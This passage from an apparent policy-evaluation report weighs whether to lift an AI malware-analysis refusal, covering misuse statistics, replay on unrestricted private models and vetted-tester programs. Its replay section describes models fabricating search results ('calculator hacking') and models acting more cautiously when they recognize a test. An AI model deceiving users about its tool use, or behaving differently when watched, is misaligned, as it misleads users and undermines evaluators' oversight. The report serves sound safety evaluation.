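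*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. Thoroughness matters for malware questions too, because someone who spends ten seconds on each could find zero cases of misuse even when some exist.

A clean sample is often weaker evidence than it looks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model giving harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would pass a 520-prompt test with no failures 59% of the time. In the malware log, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would leave about 115 harmful requests unflagged, and reviewers who read 1,000 of the unflagged requests would find none of the harmful ones 56% of the time. If they read 5,000 and still found none, the upper bound on unflagged harmful requests would drop to 117, though they would be more likely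 to find two or three.

The 1,025 harmful requests confirmed by the review also have a margin of error, which gives a range of roughly 900 to 1,150. Adding 585 to the upper end gives a cautious maximum of about 1,735 harmful requests, or 0.87% of the total.

### Requests from the same account

The rule of three applies only to independent observations. Suppose reviewers instead read the complete histories of 100 busy accounts, with 30 requests each, and find no misuse. Treating the 3,000 requests as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1%. However, a student who asks one innocent question will probably ask 29 more, so the later requests add little information. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if requests from one account are no more alike than requests from different accounts, and 1 if they are all the same. When every account sends the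 same number of requests,

design effect = 1 + (requests per account − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 3,000 requests then carry about as much information as 3,000 / 9.7 = 309 independent ones, and the bound becomes about 1%. If the correlation were 1, they would be equivalent to only 100 independent requests, and the bound would be 3%. The bound also rises when accounts differ in size. By Stevenson's formula, if the correlation is 0.3 and the standard deviation of requests per account equals the average, the 3,000 requests are equivalent to only about 160 independent ones, and the bound is close to 2%.

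Kaur calls this use of an effective sample size a rough heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows each account its own misuse rate. For the equal-sized accounts, the model gives a bound of about 0.45%, less than half the heuristic's bound but more than four times the naive one. With either method, the developer has to assume a value for the correlation, because it can't estimate how misuse clusters from a sample that contains none. Clustering mostly doesn't affect the random draw of 1,000 unflagged requests, since few of them will come from the same account.

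Clustering also matters for the decision, because the developer's limit is 1% of low-severity accounts, but the review estimated a share of requests. The 1,025 harmful requests could come from 1,025 different low-severity accounts (3.2% of them) or from about 21 accounts that sent fifty each (less than 0.1%).

Counting every account with at least one flag would include some innocent accounts. An innocent account that sends five requests has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag, if the flags are independent. The team should draw accounts at random, have reviewers judge each one as a whole, and measure the classifier's error rates by account too. *Catching One in Five* describes its corrected rates as rough illustrations, partly because it measured the judge's sensitivity in one unit and the flagged share in another.

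### When the reviewers are wrong

These calculations depend on the reviewers' labels being correct, but a reviewer who reads a malware question has to guess why someone asked it. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable. Intent is probably harder to judge, because reviewers can't see it the way the clinicians could see the replies.

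The weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes. Wrongly labeling one flagged request as harmful adds five requests to the estimate, while the same mistake in the unflagged sample adds 195. Extra reviewers should therefore check every request labeled harmful in the unflagged sample, along with a random selection of the rest. Pinterest compares its AI labels with the majority vote of three people. Voting can remove careless errors, but it doesn't help if all three reviewers wrongly associate the same technical words with attackers.

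In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, people entered their labels on a form that also showed the AI judge's verdict, which tends to pull human labels towards it. The malware team can avoid this by hiding the classifier's labels from reviewers and mixing flagged and unflagged requests. It can also publish a range when reviewers disagree. If all three reviewers agreed on only 150 of the 205 confirmed cases, the estimate for the flagged group would range from 750 requests, counting only unanimous cases, to 1,025, counting all confirmed cases.

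Many teams now use AI graders to produce the reference labels, which lets them label far more cases but leaves the grader's errors in the result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a version of GPT-5 to label all the conversations in their main study, and they caution that such measurement procedures "may be imperfect". Even a grader that gets the overall rate about right may be unreliable on individual cases. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* got 24 labels wrong, but 8 were false positives and 16 were false negatives, so they partly offset each other in the total. That balance depends on the underlying rate. If a grader made the same kinds of mistakes on rare misuse, most would be false positives, because there would be few harmful requests to miss.

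Epidemiologists also have methods for diseases that no test detects reliably, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces them. These methods often assume that different tests make unrelated errors, which is doubtful when the tests are two language models trained on much the same text.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Recent methods use human labels to correct a much larger set of machine labels. One of them, PPI++, starts from the misuse rate that people find in a random sample and adjusts it according to how typical the sample looks to the machine. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula, which in the malware case becomes

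misuse rate = human rate in sample + λ × (machine rate in full log − machine rate in sample)

where λ sets how much the machine labels count, and the method chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 requests drawn at random from the whole log and judge 12 harmful, or 0.6%. The classifier flags 3.0% of this sample but only 2.5% of the full log, so the sample probably contains a little too much misuse. With λ = 0.2, about right for this classifier, the estimate becomes 0.6% + 0.2 × (2.5% − 3.0%) = 0.5%.

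The gain from machine labels is modest when misuse is rare and most flags are false. Here, they add about as much precision as 400 extra human labels. A stratified review of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged requests would have roughly half the standard error of a simple random sample of 2,000. Teams can also combine stratified review with machine labels.

Fiedler compared PPI++ with the Rogan–Gladen correction and found that PPI++ works better with weak graders. The Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable as its denominator, sensitivity minus the false positive rate, approaches zero. For the malware classifier this difference is 0.88, yet the estimate is still fragile, so a large difference does not guarantee a stable estimate when misuse is rare.

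Fiedler's more important warning is against reusing a grader's error rates. On one set of biology questions, a grader scored 0.09 on the same measure when it marked one model's answers and 0.38 when it marked another's. When Fiedler applied the error rates from one model to both, a comparison on these questions led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. The developer would run the same risk if it measured its classifier's errors in January and used them to claim that misuse had fallen by June, because both the users and their questions might have changed.

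*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that dividing the human labels well between types of case also narrows the confidence interval. For the malware classifier, most labels should go to benign requests, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate.

The interval should reflect every source of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate 10,000 times on randomly redrawn data. Each round redraws whole scientific papers, so that items from the same paper stay together, and also redraws the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate. The malware team could do the same with accounts in place of papers.

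### What a published estimate should state

Kaur looked through nine public documents about advanced AI models and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts and reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of the prompts, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

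A team reporting a misuse estimate should give its unit, its dates, the definition of misuse and the counts behind every percentage. The team should also explain how it chose the requests to read, who labelled them, how often the labellers disagreed, and where any error rates came from. For example, the invented developer could report that it refused 200,000 malware-analysis requests in the month and that its classifier flagged 5,000 of them. Reviewers who couldn't see the flags read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged requests, and judged that the user sought harm in 205 of the flagged requests and none of the unflagged ones. The estimate is 0.51% of requests, with a cautious range of 0.45% to 0.87%. The share of accounts involved in misuse is still unknown.

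OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. A developer that changes either can relabel an old sample using the new method and publish both results, to show how much of any apparent trend comes from the change.

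## Replaying refused requests on a model the public cannot reach

A misuse estimate doesn't show what the model would have given the people who sought harm. Of the roughly 1,025 harmful malware requests that the invented developer refused in a month, some might have produced working attack code and others only general information of the kind found in an encyclopedia. The developer can find out by replaying the logged requests on a private configuration of the model with the refusal lifted, where only graders see the answers.

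### From logged prompt to graded answer

The most informative test uses the configuration the developer would release, with the blanket rule off and all other safeguards on. A second run with those safeguards also off shows how much the results depend on them. Turning off the rule is easy if it sits in a separate filter. A refusal trained into the model requires a differently trained version, whose answers may not match those of the model the developer eventually ships.

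The 2,000 requests that reviewers have read are a good place to start, because they come with human judgments of intent. As in the shadow run, earlier refusals should be removed from the context, or the model may repeat them.

Graders then judge each answer for harmful content and for added capability, meaning how much it adds to what the user could already do. In its tests of attempts to get around safeguards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) scores responses by whether they "meaningfully facilitate harm", and an automated grader can apply a similar standard to thousands of answers. To judge added capability, a malware specialist can compare at least the answers marked as harmful with what a search engine or a weaker model gives for the same question.

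Suppose the developer takes the 205 requests that reviewers confirmed as misuse and replays them on the model without the blanket rule. The model declines 120, answers 60 with freely available information, and gives real help with 25. Each request represents five in the log, so without the rule the model would have given misusers real help about 125 times a month. If 22 of the 25 requests came from the 8,000 accounts with more serious questions, only three came from the low-severity accounts for which the developer wants to lift the rule. That is about 15 requests a month, with a wide 95% interval of about 3 to 44 because the estimate is based on so few cases.

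Graders should also read the answers to benign requests, to see whether a student or a security analyst would have got anything useful and whether any answers would be dangerous if given to someone else. Checking only the filter would not show this. When Anthropic narrowed its biology rule for Fable 5, it verified that the retrained classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content, but a replay lets graders examine the answers that get past a filter.

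### OpenAI's forecasts

The most detailed evidence on the accuracy of replay comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues used it to predict how often new models would misbehave. They took conversations with one model, deleted everything after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI grader checked each final reply for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the result of a search.

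The predictions for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers fixed them on April 20, 2026, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They were not made entirely in advance, however, since GPT-5.4 was already public and the team had improved its replay setup after the release. The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, spread over three model changes, the rate of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties, because the test set found no extremist content from either model. Over all 27 rate changes,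 of any size, replay was right 20 times and challenging prompts 16 times.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. This error is easier to interpret than the correlation between predicted and actual rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where ratios are compared instead of differences. The actual rates ran from under 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, and a method can score well over such a range just by telling common behavior from rare.

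Some forecasts were much worse. One was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a closer estimate.

Across all 20 categories, replay showed no significant advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). Replay came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This weakness matters less when lifting a blanket refusal, because the current rate of harmful answers is zero and nobody would expect it to stay there. But lifting a refusal is also a bigger change than any in the study.

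To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The developer considering whether to lift its malware refusal can run the same check on a category its assistant already answers, by comparing replayed answers with the ones users received.

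OpenAI has since removed part of this error by comparing two replays. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, it ran both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same GPT-5.5 conversations, so that faults affecting both runs equally would cancel out. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, though OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories tested. The malware developer could likewise run its proposed rule and a fully unrestricted version on the same prompts, and trust the difference more than either rate.

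A developer can learn from a forecast only if someone can check it later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) implied that about 47 replies per 100,000 would break the harassment policy, and OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some of them. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000, although the measurement may have changed in between. OpenAI also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not fairly validate them, because it had changed the replay setup too much by the time the outcomes came in. A developer should keep a working copy of the old setup until it has compared predictions with results.

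### Rates that drift without a change of model

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly misbehavior rates while the same model was in use. The median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Changing the model made more difference only among the largest shifts, those above the 75th percentile. OpenAI edited the models' standing instructions and other settings during these periods, so users' habits can't explain all of the drift.

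This makes it hard to judge the effect of lifting a refusal by comparing the weeks before and after. Suppose the share of malware requests that the shadow classifier flags has varied between 2.0% and 3.0% from week to week under the refusal. If the developer lifts the refusal and the share goes from 2.3% to 2.8%, the new rule may not be the cause. A famous virus in the news or the start of a university term could produce the same rise. The developer needs many weeks of earlier data and should not change the classifier or the assistant's instructions while it measures. Better still, it can compare accounts under the old and new rules in the same weeks.

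Comparing two replays avoids the problem because both configurations receive identical prompts. The rates still go out of date as users' questions change, so Williams and colleagues suggest drawing prompts from the most recent traffic.

### From ordinary chats to refused requests

The OpenAI study measured how often models misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, not how often users seek harm. It also did not lift a refusal, so applying its results to the malware log is an inference. The nearest evidence comes from two categories in which the model complies with requests about crime. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for violent wrongdoing matched the measured rate of 15.9 per 100,000 replies, and the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 12.0 against a measured 11.4. The retrospective forecast for GPT-5.2 was much less accurate. It predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall to 6.2, but the measured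 rate rose to 24.9.

A replay normally stops after one answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were counting misbehavior in everyday conversations. Someone who spreads an attack over many questions needs the later answers, but a log of refusals doesn't contain the follow-up questions that earlier answers would have prompted. Another model can simulate the user's questions, but the results may mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on the model's safety, describes a test with simulated users in which the share of safe replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the earlier model to 90.1%. Live experiments showed no such decline, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

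A replay also leaves out people who would come only after the refusal ended. The mix of conversations changed only modestly from one GPT-5 model to the next, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. An assistant that starts answering malware questions is such a change for the people who have them.

The replay may also leave out some people in the log. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve models, and it excluded business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The same exclusions would distort a malware replay, since many security professionals probably work through a company account, and they often attach the file they want analyzed.

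Even a perfect replay does not show what would happen when people used the answers. A script that a grader marks as dangerous may fail on the target's computer, or the user may never run it. But an answer that looks like background reading may be the one piece of information that a skilled attacker lacked.

A replay will also miss most rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The malware developer's monthly log contains no more than about 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky prompts and weighting the results to correct for this, as in a stratified review. This can't reveal dangers that no logged prompt would trigger, so the developer still needs people who deliberately attack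 the model.

Replay has one clear advantage over such staged tests: models rarely recognize it as a test. A model that recognizes a test may behave more cautiously than it would with real users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labeled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of those from standard evaluations. Models may recognize a replay of the malware log more often if its placeholders for private details, such as "company server", look artificial.

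### Public conversations and outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely get to see a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated the study with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to test whether auditors could do without the logs. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private traffic. The WildChat predictions still identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

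Some predictions were much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In six categories tied to multi-step tool use, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Malware analysis often involves such tool use, so old public chats are probably a poor stand-in for it.

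Public prompts let auditors compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of them through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They also suspect that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults rather than the rare, serious ones that Petri targets.

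Auditors can't test a refused category with prompts alone, because the public model would refuse them all. The developer would have to give auditors supervised access to the private configuration, or run the auditors' prompts itself and let them grade the answers. Auditors who bring their own prompts can at least check that the developer hasn't picked easy ones.

### Guarding the answers

A replay produces the material that the refusal was meant to withhold. If the developer replays its whole log, it may end up with a collection of working malware advice sorted by how harmful it is, and it also has a model that will write more.

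OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal controls for a comparable danger, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, restricts who can use them and isolates the systems they run on. Automated monitors watch all work in which the model uses tools, and alert staff who can stop it. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet these rules. Replaying low-severity malware questions on an ordinary model needs fewer controls, but replaying the 8,000 serious accounts might need most of them.

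A developer replaying refused malware requests should run them on machines without internet access, under accounts that expire when the study ends. An automated grader can score most answers without anyone reading them, and specialists can read the rest in a system that prevents copying. Once the team has checked the grades, it can delete the most harmful answers and keep the scores and the exact settings needed to regenerate those answers. It should also keep the answers out of training data, because a later model could learn from them what the refusal was meant to withhold.

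Tools add another risk, because an assistant that can run programs might execute the malware it is analyzing or contact the attacker's server. Williams and colleagues point out that giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, they had a second model simulate each tool's results instead of running the tool. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%. For malware, the developer should leave out the network access, since even a read-only request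 to an attacker's server can reveal that someone is investigating.

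## Trusted-tester programs and what vetted users can show

Trusted testers are users the developer has vetted, and they can use the answers they get in their work, whereas nobody uses the answers from a replay. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic ran trusted-tester programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, mainly to let professionals do their work. These programs can also provide evidence about whether to lift a refusal, although they are much better for measuring how much the refusal hinders legitimate work than for measuring misuse.

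### The main programs

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or an attack. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting such requests had caused friction for good-faith users, and called the program a pilot that it would change as it learned from early participants.

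The pilot also helped correct false positives. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious traffic to a model with weaker cyber skills, and affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining Trusted Access. Individuals verified their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team.

The program now belongs to a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Under OpenAI's terms of late November 2026, what a tester gets depends on both the tier and the model. GPT-6 Sol refuses less for approved Blue users, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does so only for organizations with Red. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires separate approval on top of Red.

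Anthropic opened its strongest cyber models to selected organizations first. It considered Mythos too dangerous for general release and offers it through Project Glasswing to companies and nonprofits that defend important software and infrastructure. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported on June 2 that adding the 150 groups would bring the total to about 200.

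The separate Cyber Verification Program serves security professionals whose work Anthropic's safeguards would otherwise block. It originally had one level of access, for certain Opus and Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic said vetted users could apply to do work such as developing exploits, but the program would not unlock work such as writing ransomware. An update dated October 6 (*Cyber Verification Program*) replaced the single level with three tiers and added Mythos models.

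| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, companies and governments | Malware analysis, vulnerability triage, incident response | Standard safeguards stay on for some of the newest models |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability validation | No default cap on users |
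| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, to test them | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Both companies check who is asking for malware analysis, even though they put it in their lowest tier. That placement suggests they consider it less dangerous than developing exploits.

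The biology programs are more selective. Under its June 2026 terms, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviewed their biosafety and security controls before giving them more detailed answers on dual-use topics, and it still blocked help with weapons. The application form limits participants to research authorized by their institution and described in their application.

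Anthropic announced its Life Sciences Verification Program on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that vetted life scientists get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the public version of the same model still sends such questions to a weaker model. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life sciences researchers could apply to use the next version.

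### Designing a program to produce evidence

The invented malware developer opens a program to the 32,000 low-severity accounts. In the first month 900 of them apply, and it admits 600.

Eligibility rules determine which users the results describe. If the developer admits only companies, it will learn nothing about students, who may send many of the low-severity questions. It should therefore reserve places for students, small firms and people who work alone, and report each group's results separately. It may also need to accept different proof from each group. For example, a security-testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can show a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of evidence such as a redacted report.

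To verify identity, Anthropic requires individuals to present a physical government ID and may ask for a live selfie, while organizations provide their legal name, address and registration number. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes building on the checks that research institutions already make when they hire, train and supervise scientists. This would save the developer work but exclude anyone not affiliated with an institution.

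The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A developer that uses its testers as evidence should record how and when each account passed, so that it can recalculate its figures if a check turns out to be faulty.

Reviewers can compare a tester's later requests with the uses the program permitted. If a hospital security officer joins to examine suspicious email attachments, then asks how to hide malware from antivirus software, reviewers can consider that mismatch as well as the wording of the request. But a breach of the program's terms is not always misuse. Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal, even if the work protects those customers. The developer should count such breaches separately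 from misuse and define misuse the same way for testers as for everyone else.

Testers also need a way to report wrongful blocks. OpenAI asks for the exact error message, the model, the time, the request number if there is one, and a short description with sensitive details removed. This information lets staff find the blocked request in the log without asking the tester to send confidential files again. Because many people won't report a block, the developer should also record every block automatically.

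Testers who break the rules can lose access, but their accounts must stay in the statistics. If the developer expels five testers for misuse and then reports no misuse among the remaining 595, it has hidden a rate of 5 in 600, or 0.83%. The developer should also record why each tester left. For example, OpenAI can withdraw access from an individual who switches off a required security setting, which doesn't indicate bad intent.

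### Demand and the cost of meeting it

Application volume is evidence of demand, because each applicant wanted the answers enough to go through the checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but warns that reviews are taking longer "because of high demand". This suggests that applications were arriving faster than staff could review them, but we can't infer how many there were, because a small team can fall behind on a few hundred.

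The number of applications also differs from the number of people who want access. Anthropic accepts one application per organization, which may cover dozens of employees, and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Some applicants may mean harm. A developer should publish how many distinct applicants it had, how many it approved, and how many people those approvals cover. The size of a program like Glasswing, where the developer decides how many organizations to add, reflects the developer's readiness to grant access more than demand.

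A trusted-tester program may get few applications even when demand is high, because people may not have heard of it or may be unwilling to hand over identity documents. OpenAI wrote that it wanted very few users to need to join its early program. If applications fell after it improved its classifiers, the reason could be that fewer users needed to join or that frustrated users had moved to a competitor.

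Applications from flagged users help estimate how many flags were false positives. Suppose a developer invites the owners of 1,000 flagged accounts to verify themselves, and 300 do so and prove to have legitimate purposes. At least 30% of the flags were then false positives. The other 700 accounts may belong to attackers or to legitimate users who don't want to show a passport, so the true proportion could be much higher.

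Running a program also shows the developer how much work vetting takes. If each of the invented developer's 900 applications takes 45 minutes to review, the total is 675 hours, or a month's work for about four and a half full-time reviewers at 150 hours each. Reviewing all 32,000 low-severity accounts would take 24,000 hours, or a month's work for 160 reviewers. Individual vetting may be justified for exploit development, but it is far too much work just to let students ask what a famous virus did.

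### Blocked tasks and useful answers

Vetted testers' requests are mostly benign, so they are useful for measuring a new filter's false positives. The developer can run the filter it is considering for the public on these requests in shadow mode, while testers continue to get answers. If the 600 testers each send 40 requests a month, it will take a little over three months to collect the roughly 75,000 needed for a precise estimate, though the margin of error would be wider because requests from the same account tend to be similar.

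The result would apply to the kinds of people in the tester program. A professional might paste in part of some malware's code, while a student might ask in plain words how the malware spread. A filter could handle one of these requests well and the other badly.

Application forms can show which legitimate tasks a rule still prevents. Anthropic asks applicants for Specialized Access to describe what they can't do with Red Team Access. It also warns approved users that they may still see refusals and blocks for permitted work. If many vetted analysts report blocks on the same task, the developer can consider a narrower rule for that task before deciding whether to lift the whole refusal.

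Testers can check answers against what happens later, which replay graders can't do. An analyst who asks what a suspicious file does can compare the answer with a later laboratory report, and one who asks for a script to remove the file will find out whether it works. The developer could ask testers to record whether they used each answer and whether it proved correct. It should also follow up with testers who stopped using the model, since people who found it useless are unlikely to keep filling in forms.

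To measure the benefit of lifting a refusal, the developer needs to compare what defenders achieved with what the same defenders would have achieved with a weaker model. Anthropic wrote in June that its models had helped Glasswing participants secure critically important software, which shows that the models were useful but not how much more the participants achieved because of them. Daybreak's controls could allow such a comparison. In OpenAI's Codex app, an approved user can switch on reduced refusals for a request, and the switch is off by default. Comparing requests sent with and without it would be misleading, because users probably turn it on for harder or more suspicious-looking tasks. If the developer randomly chose which tasks started with the switch on, the difference in time or success would show the effect of the relaxed rule.

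These results come from people who can check the model's answers. An experienced analyst will notice when the model misidentifies a piece of malware, but a beginner may not. Experienced testers also can't show how much an answer would help a beginner who wanted to cause harm, since they already know much of what a beginner could learn from the model.

### Six hundred accounts and no misuse

After a month, the AI developer's reviewers find no misuse in any of the 600 vetted accounts. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. This is half the developer's 1% limit, so the result appears to justify lifting the malware refusal.

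The bound applies only to users who chose to apply and whom the developer trusted enough to accept. It doesn't cover people who would never apply, so applying it to all 32,000 accounts would introduce selection bias. It would be strong evidence if the developer had drawn the 600 accounts at random from the 32,000.

The other 31,400 accounts could include anywhere from zero to thousands of misusers. The developer can accept at most 320 in total. The upper bound for the vetted group is three, which leaves room for 317 among the others, or 1.01% of them. The developer wanted to know whether misuse in the low-severity group was below 1%. After a month of clean results, it still doesn't know whether misuse is below about 1% among the 98% of accounts it hasn't tested.

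A simple formula shows how strongly the answer depends on selection:

public odds of misuse = vetted odds of misuse / r

The odds are the number of misusers for each legitimate user, and r is a misuser's chance of applying and getting in divided by a legitimate user's chance. If misusers are a tenth as likely to join, r is 0.1, and a rate of 0.5% among vetted accounts implies a public rate of about 4.8%. If they are a hundredth as likely, the public rate is about 33%. The 0.5% bound would satisfy the 1% limit only if misusers were at least half as likely as legitimate users to join, which would mean that the vetting barely worked.

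The developer can't measure r from the program, because misusers who never apply aren't counted. Nor can it estimate r from the 300 rejected applications, since many could have failed because of a missing document.

Even for vetted accounts, the 0.5% bound relies on assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that the accounts are independent. If the 600 accounts belong to 60 companies and everyone in a company behaves alike, the developer has only 60 independent observations and the bound rises to 5%. It also assumes that all the testers used their access. For OpenAI's approved users, an administrator must enable reduced refusals, and in some products the user must also switch them on. If only 400 of the 600 testers ever got an answer to a malware question, the bound rises to 0.75%.

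The terms for OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program don't include a misuse rate for participants. If a rate were published with the number of active accounts and the number removed, a developer could use it to help decide whether to admit more people through the same checks, but not to estimate misuse by the public.

### Users who know they are being watched

Testers know that the developer has their names and can read what they ask. A tester who uses the model for an attack risks more than a blocked account, because the developer could inform their employer or the police. The same person might behave differently with an anonymous account.

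Low misuse among testers may therefore come partly from excluding bad actors and partly from deterring them. The deterrent effect should largely remain if the developer opens malware analysis to anyone who accepts the same checks and monitoring, but much of it will disappear if the developer answers anonymous accounts. So the 600 clean accounts are better evidence for admitting another 600 than for ending the refusal, though later applicants may differ from the first.

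*Know Your Scientist* makes a related argument from banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to verify their customers and monitor their transactions. It argues that monitoring is needed to detect gradual misuse, and verified identities to show who was responsible. A count of zero misuse from an unmonitored group would be even less informative, since it would be zero whatever the users did.

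Monitoring conflicts with zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer keeps none of a customer's prompts or answers, so reviewers have nothing to read. If the developer refuses to offer this term, some companies that investigate break-ins may not join, and the program will underestimate demand among the people it was meant to serve.

Anthropic requires data retention for its Cyber Verification Program but allows exceptions. An organization that already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the program with zero retention for internal work. OpenAI treats trusted access and zero retention as separate approvals. For GPT-6 Cyber, it requires projects with zero retention to set up an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

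Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Automated monitoring runs on data that the customer stores in its own cloud, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. Anthropic says this gives customers the privacy of zero retention while still preventing misuse. It seems well suited to catching a stolen account or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch these as much as Anthropic does. It is weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic's count of misuse also depends on each customer's judgment, unless all customers apply the same definition and report how many accounts they reviewed.

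Until such a system has been shown to work, the developer in the malware example should leave accounts it can't review out of the misuse calculation. If 150 of the 600 accounts have zero retention, the upper bound is calculated from the other 450 and rises to 0.67%. The 150 can still provide evidence about demand and usefulness.

### Missing users and the burden of verification

The programs leave out many people for reasons unrelated to how they would behave. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program isn't available on its free plan, and OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a paid plan and be at least 18. Individuals can't apply for either of Anthropic's higher tiers or for Daybreak Red. Neither company normally lets approved users pass their access on to customers, although Anthropic accepts applications for certain managed services and products. A small business that relies on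 an outside security product may therefore benefit from these models without appearing in the evidence, or may not benefit.

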